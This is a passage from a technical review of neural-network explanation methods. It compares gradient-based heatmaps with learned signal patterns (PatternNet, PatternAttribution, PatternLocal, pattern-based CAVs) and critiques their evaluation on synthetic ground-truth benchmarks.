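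The gradient and the active-neuron rule still differ in two ways. The gradient sets a silent neuron's value to zero and leaves the others unchanged, while the active-neuron rule divides the full relevance among the active neurons. The saliency map also has no gate at the input, because no ReLU precedes the pixels. A black pixel can therefore have a large gradient, so a saliency map can highlight the gap in a four.

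The DeConvNet's backward ReLU does not depend on forward activity, so in the table the silent neuron passes on the largest value and neuron 2, although active, passes on nothing.

Directly after introducing the mask, Kindermans and colleagues claimed that all these methods share one assumption. In hidden layers, the version of that assumption restricted to active inputs fits the saliency map but not a DeConvNet, which can send a signal through neurons that didn't fire. Pooling switches reduce the mismatch because they mostly point to active neurons.

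Guided backpropagation keeps only neuron 1, which happens to contain the signal. Like the z+ rule, it succeeds because the suppressor has a negative weight in this example. It would keep a suppressor with a positive weight.

A comparison by Springenberg and colleagues shows how much forward activity affects the pictures. They took a network trained without pooling and added max-pooling afterwards to obtain switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, but the DeConvNet failed completely without them. They suggested that the pattern of active ReLUs takes the place of the switches. Because adding pooling after training might have put the DeConvNet at a disadvantage, they also tried a network trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

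Clearer pictures are weak evidence for restricting propagation to active neurons, though, because Nie and colleagues had shown that adding up the active filters tends to reproduce the input even in a random network. The mask also ties the heatmap to the input more directly. On a clean image with black coded as zero, the active-neuron rule gives every black pixel zero relevance, so the heatmap can't extend beyond the digit, whatever the network has learned.

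*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) contrasts the gradient's on/off factor with the DeConvNet's backward ReLU, which is continuous in the signal it receives, and suggests that this continuity may help the DeConvNet capture features of the whole object. It also notes that a DeConvNet doesn't normalise its signal at each layer, so a few large values can dominate the heatmap. The active-neuron rule, by contrast, normalises at every neuron but switches abruptly.

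Any gate can be applied in all layers or only in some. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests DeConvNets and guided backpropagation in two versions, with the modified ReLU step either in the convolutional layers only or throughout the network. One could likewise apply the mask only in hidden layers and use another rule at the pixels, which would avoid the dependence on how black is coded.

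### The MNIST noise experiment

Kindermans and colleagues tested the active-neuron rule on MNIST handwritten digits. Their network had one hidden layer of 200 fully connected ReLU neurons and a softmax output, which turns the class scores into probabilities. They scaled the images to between 0 and 1 and added normally distributed noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.8. They started each explanation from the class score before the softmax.

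Four methods were compared by eye: the saliency map, the z-rule, the w-squared rule restricted to active neurons, and the a+ rule, which learns its directions from data. One set of heatmaps showed the effect of increasing noise, and another showed several digits at a noise level of 0.2.

| Method | As noise increased | Several digits at noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Followed the structure of the input, with considerable background noise, and stayed quite stable | Much relevance outside the digit |
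| z-rule | Very crisp without noise, then deteriorated | Almost all relevance on the digit |
| Active-neuron w-squared rule | Changed much less than the z-rule and gave positive relevance to the entire image | Much relevance outside the digit |
| a+ rule | Changed much less than the z-rule and concentrated on the centre | Black areas beside the digit more relevant than the digit itself |

The z-rule, which treats the whole input as signal, behaved as Kindermans and colleagues had predicted. They pointed out that its output was crisp on clean images partly because many of the pixels were zero, and zero pixels get no relevance under this rule.

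The active-neuron rule's stability is less informative than it looks, because a map that ignored the image entirely would be even more stable. Once noise has made every pixel non-zero, the rule's heatmap is a mixture of fixed pictures of squared weights, as it was in the digit-pair test.

Kindermans and colleagues attributed the relevance across the whole image to the gradient, which has non-zero weights everywhere. By the mask's definition, relevance can cover the whole image only if the image is noisy, since black pixels in a clean image should receive none. The heatmap should therefore change sharply as soon as any noise is present. They mention no such change, and their explanation would apply equally well to the plain w-squared rule at the pixels.

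Squaring the weights probably blurred the heatmaps further. It removes the sign, so a hidden neuron with a large negative weight to the score for "four" receives as much relevance from that score as one with an equally large positive weight. The heatmap therefore mixes the weights of both neurons.

The noise also wasn't a distractor in the generative model's sense. It was probably independent from pixel to pixel, in which case training on it would turn the filters towards the signal, which favours the gradient-direction assumption. The paper doesn't state whether each noise level used a separately trained network, so differences between the heatmaps may come from the weights as well as the inputs.

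Kindermans and colleagues did not score the heatmaps, and they could not say which method was right because the true signal in an MNIST digit is unknown. They defended the a+ rule's focus on the centre as reasonable because the images differ there. Someone who expects an explanation to show the digit would find the z-rule's focus on the ink just as reasonable. They called the evaluation preliminary and asked for benchmarks in which the relevant component is known.

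Kindermans and colleagues' 2017 comparison of signal estimators included the plain filter direction but not the masked one, so it doesn't show whether the mask brings the assumed pattern closer to the data in a trained network.

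## Learning the signal direction from data

Haufe's covariance formula needs only a neuron's inputs and outputs, so anyone with the training data can estimate a pattern instead of assuming one. Kindermans and colleagues applied this to neural networks with a new propagation rule in 2016 and with two explanation methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, in 2017.

### The a-rule and the a+ rule

The a-rule runs a regression for each neuron. It takes the neuron's inputs and its output before the ReLU for many examples, then regresses each input on the output. The slopes form the vector

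â = XXᵀw / (wᵀXXᵀw)

where each column of X contains the inputs from one example. This vector replaces w as the search direction for the root point, so input i receives the relevance R · w_i â_i. Each neuron gets its own regression, because Kindermans and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that the neurons are independent.

A neuron's shares are the same for every image under the a-rule but depend on the image under the a+ rule. If the inputs come from a ReLU layer, the a+ rule sets the pattern entries of inactive inputs to zero and rescales the rest.

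For example, the three-input neuron from the previous section has inputs s + d, d and t, weights (1, −1, 2) and output s + 2t. If s, d and t vary independently and s and t have equal variance, the covariance formula gives the pattern (0.2, 0, 0.4). At the input (2, 1, 0), where the output is 1, the a-rule assigns 0.2 to input 1 and 0.8 to input 3, even though input 3 is zero. The a+ rule drops input 3 and rescales the pattern to (1, 0, 0), so input 1 correctly receives all the relevance. The active-neuron w-squared rule uses the same mask but gives half of the relevance to the distractor.

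Pixels don't come from a ReLU layer, so the a+ rule doesn't mask them. A black pixel keeps the share of relevance determined by its weight and pattern entry, which helps explain why the black areas beside the MNIST digits got more relevance than the digits.

The regression formula multiplies raw values without subtracting their averages, so it matches the covariance formula only if the inputs or the output average zero. Pixels scaled to between 0 and 1 do not average zero. In the two-channel example, suppose the brain signal has a mean and variance of 1 and the heartbeat has a mean of 5. The raw regression then gives the pattern (3.5, 2.5) instead of the correct (1, 0).

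### From root points to signal estimators

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues restated the problem using signal estimators. A signal estimator S(x) is a formula that estimates the signal in the input x, and the residual x − S(x) is its estimate of the distractor. The table shows four estimators applied to the readings (7, 5), with output y = 2. The brain signal and the heartbeat both average zero.

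| Estimator | S(x) | Estimated signal | Relevance of channels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | x | (7, 5) | 7 and −5 |
| Filter-based | w y / (w·w) | (1, −1) | 1 and 1 |
| Linear pattern | a y | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 |
| Two-component | a₊ y if y > 0, otherwise a₋ y | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 |

The identity estimator corresponds to the z-rule and the filter-based estimator to the w-squared rule. The other two learn their patterns from data.

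To derive the linear pattern, Kindermans and colleagues required that the residual contain nothing that covaries with the output:

cov[x − S(x), y] = 0, and therefore cov[S(x), y] = cov[x, y]

Many estimators satisfy this condition, including the identity, whose residual is always zero. A further assumption is needed to choose among them. Since a linear neuron can only extract a linear signal, they assumed that S(x) = a y for some fixed vector a. This leads back to Haufe's formula for a single neuron:

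a = cov[x, y] / Var(y)

Because it uses covariances, it avoids the error that non-zero averages cause in the a-rule.

### Separate patterns for firing and non-firing cases

A ReLU outputs zero whenever y is negative, so the weights only need to cancel the distractors when the neuron fires. The inputs may vary with y differently when it doesn't fire, in which case a single regression mixes the two relationships.

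Suppose a neuron with weights (1, −1) receives a left and a right pixel. Half of the images have a spot of light on the left and half have one on the right. The spot's strength u varies, and a background d brightens or darkens both pixels equally. The output y is u for a left spot and −u for a right spot, so the ReLU passes only left spots, whose signal is (u, 0). But the regression uses all the images. Across them, the left pixel rises with y only when y is positive, and the right pixel falls as y rises only when y is negative. The regression averages these cases and gives the linear pattern (0.5, −0.5). For the pixel values (7, 5), it estimates the signal as (1, −1), which is also the filter's estimate.

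The two-component estimator fits one pattern, a₊, to the firing cases and another, a₋, to the rest. Let π be the fraction of examples in which the neuron fires, and let E₊ and E₋ denote averages over the firing and non-firing examples. The covariance splits into two parts:

cov[x, y] = π (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) + (1 − π)(E₋[xy] − E₋[x] E[y])

Kindermans and colleagues matched the signal's covariance to each part separately. For the firing cases this gives

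a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) / (w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]))

and a₋ has the same form with E₋. If the background averages zero, a₊ is (1, 0) and a₋ is (0, −1) in the two-spot example, so the estimated signal is the spot itself in both cases. The non-firing pattern is needed even though the ReLU discards those cases, because otherwise the residual would reveal whether the neuron had fired.

The formula combines averages over the firing examples with E[y], the average output over all examples, so it is sensitive to constant offsets in the inputs. If the background averages 5 and every spot has strength 2, a₊ becomes (3.5, 2.5), and the estimated signal for (7, 5) is the whole input. Activations from a ReLU layer usually have such an offset because they are never negative. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and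 colleagues, 2021) gives a version with E₊[y] in place of E[y]. The offset doesn't affect this version, but it no longer guarantees that the residual is uncorrelated with the output.

a₊ differs from the pattern in the a+ rule of 2016, despite the similar notation. The a+ rule fits one pattern to all examples and masks the inputs that are inactive in a particular image. The two-component estimator selects examples by whether the neuron fires, and its patterns keep an entry for every input, including inactive ones.

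### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Both methods run ordinary backpropagation with different weights. PatternNet replaces each neuron's weight vector w with a₊ and returns a picture of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution replaces each weight w_i with the product w_i a₊_i and returns relevances. The ReLU gates work as they do for a saliency map, so nothing passes through an inactive neuron. If a pattern assigns relevance to an inactive hidden neuron, PatternAttribution loses that relevance, while the a+ rule would pass it to the active neurons.

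In the two-channel example, PatternNet multiplies the output 2 by (1, 0) and returns (2, 0). PatternAttribution multiplies the output by (1 × 1, −1 × 0) and also returns (2, 0). The results differ if both channels contain the brain signal. For example, if x1 = 3s + d and x2 = 2s + d, the pattern is (3, 2). With s = 2, PatternNet returns (6, 4), the brain signal in each channel, and PatternAttribution returns the true relevances, (6, −4).

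Fitting each neuron separately causes a problem when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose two hidden neurons both extract s from the original two channels, and the output neuron averages them. The output neuron's pattern is (1, 1), so at s = 2 PatternNet sends a 2 to each hidden neuron. Each hidden neuron returns (2, 0), and these add up to (4, 0), twice the true signal. PatternAttribution avoids this because the output weights of 0.5 divide the relevance between the duplicates.

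Learning the patterns for VGG16 took Kindermans and colleagues three to four hours on four GPUs. After that, each explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

### Scoring an estimator by its residual

To compare estimators in a trained network, where the true signal is unknown, Kindermans and colleagues measured how much information about the output remains in the residual:

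ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(y, v·(x − S(x)))

The vector v is a linear readout used to reconstruct the neuron's output from the estimated distractor. Least-squares regression gives the best v. A score of 1 means that the readout recovers none of the output. A score of 0 means that it recovers the output perfectly, so the estimator missed the signal.

They applied this measure to the image classifier VGG16. They fitted the learned estimators on half of the ImageNet training set, fitted the readouts on the other half, and computed the scores on the 50,000 validation images. Random directions, the baseline, removed almost no information. The filter-based estimator removed some information in the first layer but little more than random directions in the higher layers. The two learned estimators removed much more in every layer. They performed about equally well in all but one convolutional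 layer, and the two-component estimator was best in the fully connected layers.

Kindermans and colleagues concluded that a network's weights do not correspond to the features it detects. Their experiment is direct evidence against the gradient-direction assumption in a trained network, because it tests individual neurons on real images. But a low ρ doesn't mean that the filter points far from the pattern. In the two-channel example, the filter is always 45° from the pattern, but it scores 0.90 if the heartbeat's standard deviation is five times the brain signal's, 0.55 if they are equal, and 0.02 if the heartbeat's is a tenth as large. The score falls because a weaker heartbeat makes the brain signal left in the residual easier to detect. If the distractor lies at 80° to the signal and is 2% as strong, the filter is only 10° from the pattern but scores 0.01.

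The measure also favours estimators fitted to the covariance. Kindermans and colleagues derived both learned estimators by requiring the residual to have no covariance with the output, which is also the condition for a perfect ρ. The linear pattern therefore must score 1 for any neuron on the data used to fit it. The VGG16 test used new images, so it shows that the fitted patterns generalise, but their higher scores than the filter's aren't independent evidence that they are the true signal.

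An estimator can get a perfect score by including too much of the input in its signal estimate. The identity estimator leaves an empty residual, so no readout can recover anything from it. Kindermans and colleagues did not include it in this comparison. In the two-spot example, the filter-based estimator and the linear pattern also score 1, because their residual, d + |y|/2 in both pixels, is uncorrelated with y. Yet both return (1, −1) where the signal is (2, 0).

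The linear pattern's lower score in the fully connected layers is harder to explain. Kindermans and colleagues attributed it to the ReLUs, but a ReLU after the neuron can't affect the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output before the ReLU. Estimation error probably explains some of the shortfall. The first fully connected layer of VGG16 has 25,088 inputs, and with about 640,000 training images, random errors in the pattern alone would let an ideal readout reach a correlation of roughly √(25,088 / 640,000), or 0.2. The two-component estimator has similar errors, so they don't explain its higher score. Scoring against the output after the ReLU would explain it, because the linear pattern can leave |y| in the residual, and |y| correlates with that output.

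### The patch test and its conflicting result

The second test covered the whole network. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked them by total relevance. They replaced the 100 highest-ranked patches one at a time, in order, each with its average colour. After each replacement, they recorded the probability of the class that the network had originally predicted. This probability should fall quickly if the heatmap is good. The 100 patches make up about 16% of a 224 × 224 image.

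Random ordering did worst, followed by the linear pattern and then the filter-based estimator. The identity estimator did slightly better than the filter, and the two-component estimator did best by a large margin. The linear pattern did worse than the filter here, although it did better on ρ.

One reason may be that ρ is computed over both firing and non-firing cases, whereas the backward pass uses only neurons that fired. In the two-spot example, the linear pattern divides the relevance equally between the pixels and the two-component estimator correctly gives it all to the left one, yet both score 1 on ρ. The VGG16 results fit this explanation, because the two estimators had similar scores in the convolutional layers but their heatmaps differed greatly in quality on the patch test.

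Like other faithfulness tests, the patch test rewards heatmaps that highlight suppressors. This could help the filter-based and identity estimators. It might even help the two-component estimator, because the offset in its formula makes w_i a₊_i partly reflect how much input i contributes to the output on average when the neuron fires. The altered images are also unlike anything in the training set, so the probability may fall for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

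The two-component estimator did better than the filter in both tests, but neither test is enough to establish that it finds the true signal. Kindermans and colleagues noted that PatternNet's pictures looked close to the original image even though it doesn't use the extra rectifiers of a DeConvNet or guided backpropagation, but an estimator that includes the distractor would also produce such pictures.

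Mayor-Torres and colleagues used a test that avoids the unfamiliar images. They trained a convolutional network to recognise, from EEG recordings of 88 adolescents, which of four emotions a face in a photograph showed. They then removed the inputs that each method ranked highest and retrained the network without them. Accuracy after removing PatternNet's top inputs did not differ significantly from accuracy after removing random ones. No method was best in every setting, and they recommended starting with SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input, because it is the easiest to implement. But they had whitened the recordings before training. Whitening makes filters and patterns more similar, so there was less to correct by learning the patterns, at least in the first layer.

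### Patterns for concepts in hidden layers

The same correction applies to a human-chosen concept, such as "band-aid" in photographs of skin lesions. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a hidden layer that should point from the activations of images without the concept to those of images with it. Researchers usually train a linear classifier, often a support vector machine, to separate the two groups and take its weights as the CAV. Those weights are a filter. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed using the pattern instead:

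h = cov[activations, t] / Var(t)

where t is the concept label. For a label with two values, 0 and 1, this is simply the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

When someone rescales an activation, the pattern changes to match, unlike the weights of most classifiers. If a concept lies along (1, 1) and the filter is also (1, 1), multiplying the first activation by 10 moves the concept to (10, 1). An unpenalised logistic regression compensates by dividing its first weight by 10, so the filter becomes (0.1, 1), which is 79° from the concept's new direction. Pahde and colleagues pointed out that normalising the activations helps, but that researchers often skip this step.

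The choice between a filter and a pattern matters for testing with CAVs (TCAV), which measures whether a concept influences a class score. For each image with the concept, TCAV takes the dot product of the CAV and the score's gradient at the hidden layer. It then computes the fraction of these images for which the result is positive. A fraction near 0.5 means little influence. The gradient is a filter. The CAV should be a pattern, because the dot product is then the change in the score when the concept becomes stronger.

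A concept along (1, 1) has no effect on the output of a model with gradient (1, −1). If a distractor varies along (1, 0), the filter that detects the concept is (0, 1), and TCAV gives a negative influence. If the distractor varies along (0, 1), the filter is (1, 0), and TCAV gives a positive influence. Pahde and colleagues simulated this model and found that the influence computed from the filter changed with the distractor's angle, while the influence computed from the pattern stayed at zero.

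They also trained networks on synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part, and the TCAV fraction should have been as far from 0.5 as possible. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, only the pattern produced this result, not the filters. For ResNet18 every method produced it, but the sensitivity was spread over the whole image instead of concentrated on the defining part.

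To measure accuracy more directly, Pahde and colleagues created pairs of images with and without a concept and took the difference in activations as the true direction. The pattern was closer to this direction than the filter was in every convolutional layer of VGG16, on three data sets. Like ρ, this measure favours the pattern, because the pattern is a difference between two averages and so estimates the average of these pairwise differences, provided that the images with and without the concept are otherwise alike.

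A model-correction experiment provides more independent evidence. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on two data sets with artificial shortcuts, adding a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in one and brightening 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in the other. They fine-tuned each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV, to stop it from using the shortcut. The table shows accuracy on test images that all contained the shortcut, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on clean images before and after correction with the pattern. "Best filter" is the best of four linear classifiers. Standard errors are about 0.01.

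| Network and shortcut | Uncorrected | Best filter | Pattern | Clean images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.82, 0.80 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84, 0.76 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76, 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87, 0.86 |
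| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79, 0.74 |

The pattern did better than the filters in five of the six cases, most clearly for VGG16 with the timestamp, where it also reduced the share of relevance on the timestamp from 0.62 to 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the best filter. For ResNet18 with the brightness shortcut, a filter did better. Pahde and colleagues suggested that other useful signals may have been correlated with the shortcut. A pattern includes everything that covaries with the concept, so penalising it can also suppress features that the network needs. This may be why ResNet18 lost eight percentage points on clean images after the timestamp correction.

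The gains were smaller for real artefacts. When Pahde and colleagues pasted band-aids onto the test images, VGG16 had an accuracy of 0.75 before correction, 0.78 with the best filter and 0.79 with the pattern. ResNet18's accuracy didn't change with any method, and EfficientNet-B0's fell from 0.82 to 0.79 with the pattern. These two networks had relied little on band-aids before correction.

Filters remained better at detecting whether an image contained a concept, which is what a classifier is trained to do. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommended filters for methods such as concept bottleneck models, which identify the concepts in an image and use them to make a prediction.

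## Tests on data whose signal is known

The MNIST experiment couldn't show which heatmap was right, because the true signal in a digit is unknown. In synthetic data, the experimenter adds the signal and knows where it is. Kindermans and colleagues asked for benchmarks of this kind in 2016, and most of those described here come from groups that include Stefan Haufe. These benchmarks apply the statistical association property, so a method scores worse for highlighting a suppressor. Readers who think a method is right to highlight suppressors will interpret the scores differently.

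### A problem with two inputs

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common explanation methods return for a version of Haufe's two-channel classifier. The label is +1 or −1 and affects only x1. The noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best classifier, scaled to length 1, has the weights

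w1 = α, w2 = −α c s1/s2, where α = 1 / √(1 + (c s1/s2)²)

These weights are also the gradient. The suppressor's weight is zero only if c is zero, and it can be arbitrarily larger in magnitude than the first weight. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are (0.70, −0.71).

For the pattern, Wilming and colleagues give, up to scale,

a1 = α s1² (1 − c²), a2 = 0

This version uses the covariance of the noise alone. With the covariance of all the data, as in Haufe's formula, a1 becomes α(1 + s1²(1 − c²)) and a2 stays at zero. The difference matters when c is close to 1 or −1, because the noise-only version then gives even the informative input almost no importance.

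| Method | What it measures | Importance of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit change in the input | −α c s1/s2 |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted to the outputs for altered copies of the input | Proportional to the gradient |
| SHAP, assuming independent inputs | Average change in output from adding the input to sets of other inputs | −α c (s1/s2) x2 |
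| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error after setting the input's weight to zero | α² c² s1² |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the input across examples | 2α² c² s1² |
| Pattern | Covariance of the input with the output | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among examples with the same input value | 0 |
| FIRM | How much that average varies with the input value | 0 |

Saliency maps, DeConvNets, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients assign importance to the suppressor, as the gradient does. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the nearest input that would change the decision. PatternNet and PatternAttribution assign it zero importance.

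Wilming and colleagues pointed out that the successful methods all use the correlations in the training data. Using these correlations is not enough, because a variant of SHAP that accounts for the dependence between inputs still gives the suppressor a non-zero value. The methods in the last three rows succeed because they examine how the output varies with one input across the data, and the best classifier's output is independent of x2.

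The analysis covers one linear model and a suppressor with no relation at all to the label. Wilming and colleagues expected real suppressors to carry a little signal, and acknowledged that it is unclear how much importance these should get.

### Tetrominoes on noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear problems. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, on a noisy background. The network has to solve one of four tasks:

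- In the linear task, a T appears near the top left in one class and an L near the bottom right in the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether their signs match.
- In the "rigid" task, a T or an L appears at a random position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.

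The background is white noise (independent from pixel to pixel), the same noise smoothed over about ten pixels, or a greyscale photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a pixel just outside the shape then has nearly the same noise as a pixel inside it, and a network can subtract one from the other. White noise has no shared noise to subtract, so the weights of a linear model point along the signal. If the gradient-direction assumption were at fault, one would therefore expect results to differ between white and smoothed noise.

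Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on three kinds of model: logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. One score, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how far the importance would have to move to reach the shape's pixels. Another is the share of the total importance on those pixels.

In most cases, explanations were worse with correlated noise than with white noise. The drop was clearest in the share of importance that fell on the shape in the rigid task. Clark and colleagues published the results for each method as box plots without numerical values, so only the direction and rough size of the differences are known. The methods, which included saliency maps, DeConvNets and guided backpropagation, mostly scored similarly within the same task and model.

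PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear and XOR tasks. On white noise, PatternAttribution had the largest share of importance on the shape for the fully connected network in both tasks and for logistic regression in the linear task. Both methods did worse when the shape could move, probably because they learn one fixed pattern per neuron, and averaging over images with the shape in different places blurs that pattern. Neither method has XOR results for the convolutional network, because the version of the network they need failed to train reliably.

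The comparison between backgrounds is flawed because Clark and colleagues chose the signal strength separately for each background so that the models reached at least 80% accuracy. The table shows the weight of the signal in the image and the accuracy of the fully connected network.

| Task | Signal weight, white | Accuracy, white | Signal weight, correlated | Accuracy, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
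| Linear | 0.03 | 87.9% | 0.02 | 100.0% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 85.8% | 0.04 | 89.2% |
| Rigid | 0.575 | 88.9% | 0.375 | 99.5% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 100.0% |

Only the XOR task has the same signal weight on both backgrounds. In the other tasks, the correlated images contain a weaker signal, which alone could make the explanations worse. Still, the accuracies suggest that the networks used suppressors. In the linear task, the network was more accurate on correlated noise even though the signal was a third weaker, which is what you would expect if it cancelled the background.

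A Laplace filter, an edge detector that uses no information from the network, scored better than nearly all the explanation methods in the rigid and XOR tasks with correlated noise. The filter compares each pixel with its neighbours, which cancels the smooth background and leaves the outline of the shape. A method can therefore score well on these images by finding edges, without any information about what the network learned.

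### Changing only the correlation

Two later experiments give better evidence than the original comparison that correlated noise causes the errors. In one, Gjølbye and colleagues kept the signal weight in the XOR task at 0.2 and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Every method they compared except their own, PatternLocal, got worse as the share of smoothed noise grew.

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, instead removed or reduced the dependence between pixels. They applied five transformations to 8 × 8-pixel XAI-TRIS images with correlated backgrounds and trained new models on the transformed images. Three transformations brought the average score across tasks and 16 explanation methods almost back to the level for white noise. The other two helped less. One, Cholesky whitening, processes the pixels in order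 and leaves the first one unchanged, so its result depends on where the order starts. The gains also varied between explanation methods.

This fits the theory, since filters and patterns agree in whitened data. But agreement between them does not put the importance on the right original channel. If we whiten the two-channel example, with a brain signal of variance 1 and a heartbeat of variance 25, while keeping the new channels as close as possible to the old ones, the new channels are

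0.77 x1 − 0.64 x2 and −0.64 x1 + 0.79 x2

In these coordinates, the filter and the pattern are both (0.77, −0.64). The second channel has 41% of the squared weight, down from 50%. That weight is now appropriate, because whitening has mixed some of the brain signal into the channel. A viewer who mistakes the whitened channel for the original second channel would still be misled.

Whitening also amplifies directions in which the data vary little, so it should make a sharp-edged shape stand out more against a smooth background. This may explain part of the improvement.

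### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal to apply Haufe's correction to nonlinear models, one input at a time. It works in two steps. A method such as LIME first fits a linear model w near the input to be explained. PatternLocal then takes the training data, gives more weight to examples near that input, and regresses their features on the linear model's output ỹ = w·x. With a penalty λ to stabilise the estimate, the explanation is

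a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where both statistics use the weighted data. The regression uses the linear model's output because the true labels would explain the task instead of the network. For large images, PatternLocal can work with groups of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.

The XOR example from the first section has inputs x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. Its gradient was (1, 2, 1) at s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, and in general it is

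w = (s2, s1, s1 − s2)

so the suppressor x3 has a non-zero weight whenever s1 and s2 differ.

For the whole data set, the covariance of x3 with ỹ is Var(d)(w1 − w2 + w3). The sum in parentheses is always zero, so the suppressor x3 gets an entry of zero. If s1 and s2 have variance 1, the remaining entries are w1 and w2, which gives (1, 2, 0). Gjølbye and colleagues concluded that PatternLocal assigns zero to x3 for any kernel (the function that weights examples by distance) that treats all directions alike.

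Their proof uses the covariances of the whole data set, but weighting by distance changes them. Suppose that s1, s2 and d are Gaussian and that an example at distance r gets the weight exp(−r²/2h²), where h is the width of the kernel. The covariance is then

Cov(x3, ỹ) = w3 Var(x3) / (1 + h²)

where the variance also comes from the weighted data. For a finite width, this is zero only if w3 is already zero. The table gives the explanation at the same point when d has variance 1 and λ is zero, scaled so that the second entry is 2.

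| Kernel width h | x1 | x2 | x3 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 2 | 0.98 |

With a narrow kernel, PatternLocal returns the gradient it was meant to correct. The examples that still have much weight lie close together and are spread equally in every direction, so each filter points in the same direction as its pattern. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, Gjølbye and colleagues found that x3 had almost no importance, as one would expect with a wide kernel.

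The calculation also requires centring the data within the neighbourhood, but their definition of the regression omits this step. Without centring, a very narrow kernel returns the input itself divided by ỹ, which is the z-rule's assumed pattern.

A very wide kernel avoids both problems by multiplying the local gradient by the covariance matrix of the whole data set. That works in the XOR example because the distractor affects the inputs the same way everywhere. If its direction differed between regions of the data, a wide kernel would mix those regions, and a narrow one would leave the suppressor in place.

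On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other explanation methods in the XOR and rigid tasks. But in the rigid task with correlated noise, it was no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues published these results as plots, without numerical values, and did not include PatternNet or PatternAttribution in the comparison.

Tuning probably favoured PatternLocal, which had four adjustable settings. LIME had one, and saliency maps and guided backpropagation had none. For each data set, an automatic search chose the settings that brought the explanations closest to the true shapes on validation images. With real data, the true shapes aren't available for tuning, and the right kernel width depends on unknown features of the distractor.

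The search also took most of the computing time, at 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores for each task and signal strength. Training a classifier took 10 to 15 minutes on one core.

### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Gjølbye and colleagues also used a benchmark by Marta Oliveira and colleagues that adds artificial lesions to real brain scans. Each image is a 128 × 128-pixel slice from a healthy adult, with three to five bright spots added as lesions. A convolutional network classifies the spots as compact or irregular. There were only 2,500 training images, each with 16,384 pixels, so PatternLocal and LIME used superpixels.

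The table gives the earth mover's distance and the share of importance outside the lesions, and lower is better for both. The last two columns include only areas with an importance above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

| Method | Distance, all areas | Share outside, all areas | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
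| Saliency map | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

Over all areas, PatternLocal beat only LIME. Above the threshold, it had the smallest distance but placed more of its importance outside the lesions than the gradient-based methods did. For those methods, the share outside varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.43, compared with 0.06 for PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues considered the threshold more realistic because users often look only at the most important regions. The figures show an improvement over LIME, the method that PatternLocal corrects, but they do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperformed existing methods on both benchmarks.

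Superpixels explain part of the poor result, because any superpixel that crosses the edge of a lesion includes some healthy tissue. The benchmark may also contain less suppression than XAI-TRIS. In Gjølbye and colleagues' formula, a lesion replaces the tissue under it with a fixed brightness instead of adding to it, so the network would have little background to cancel inside a lesion.

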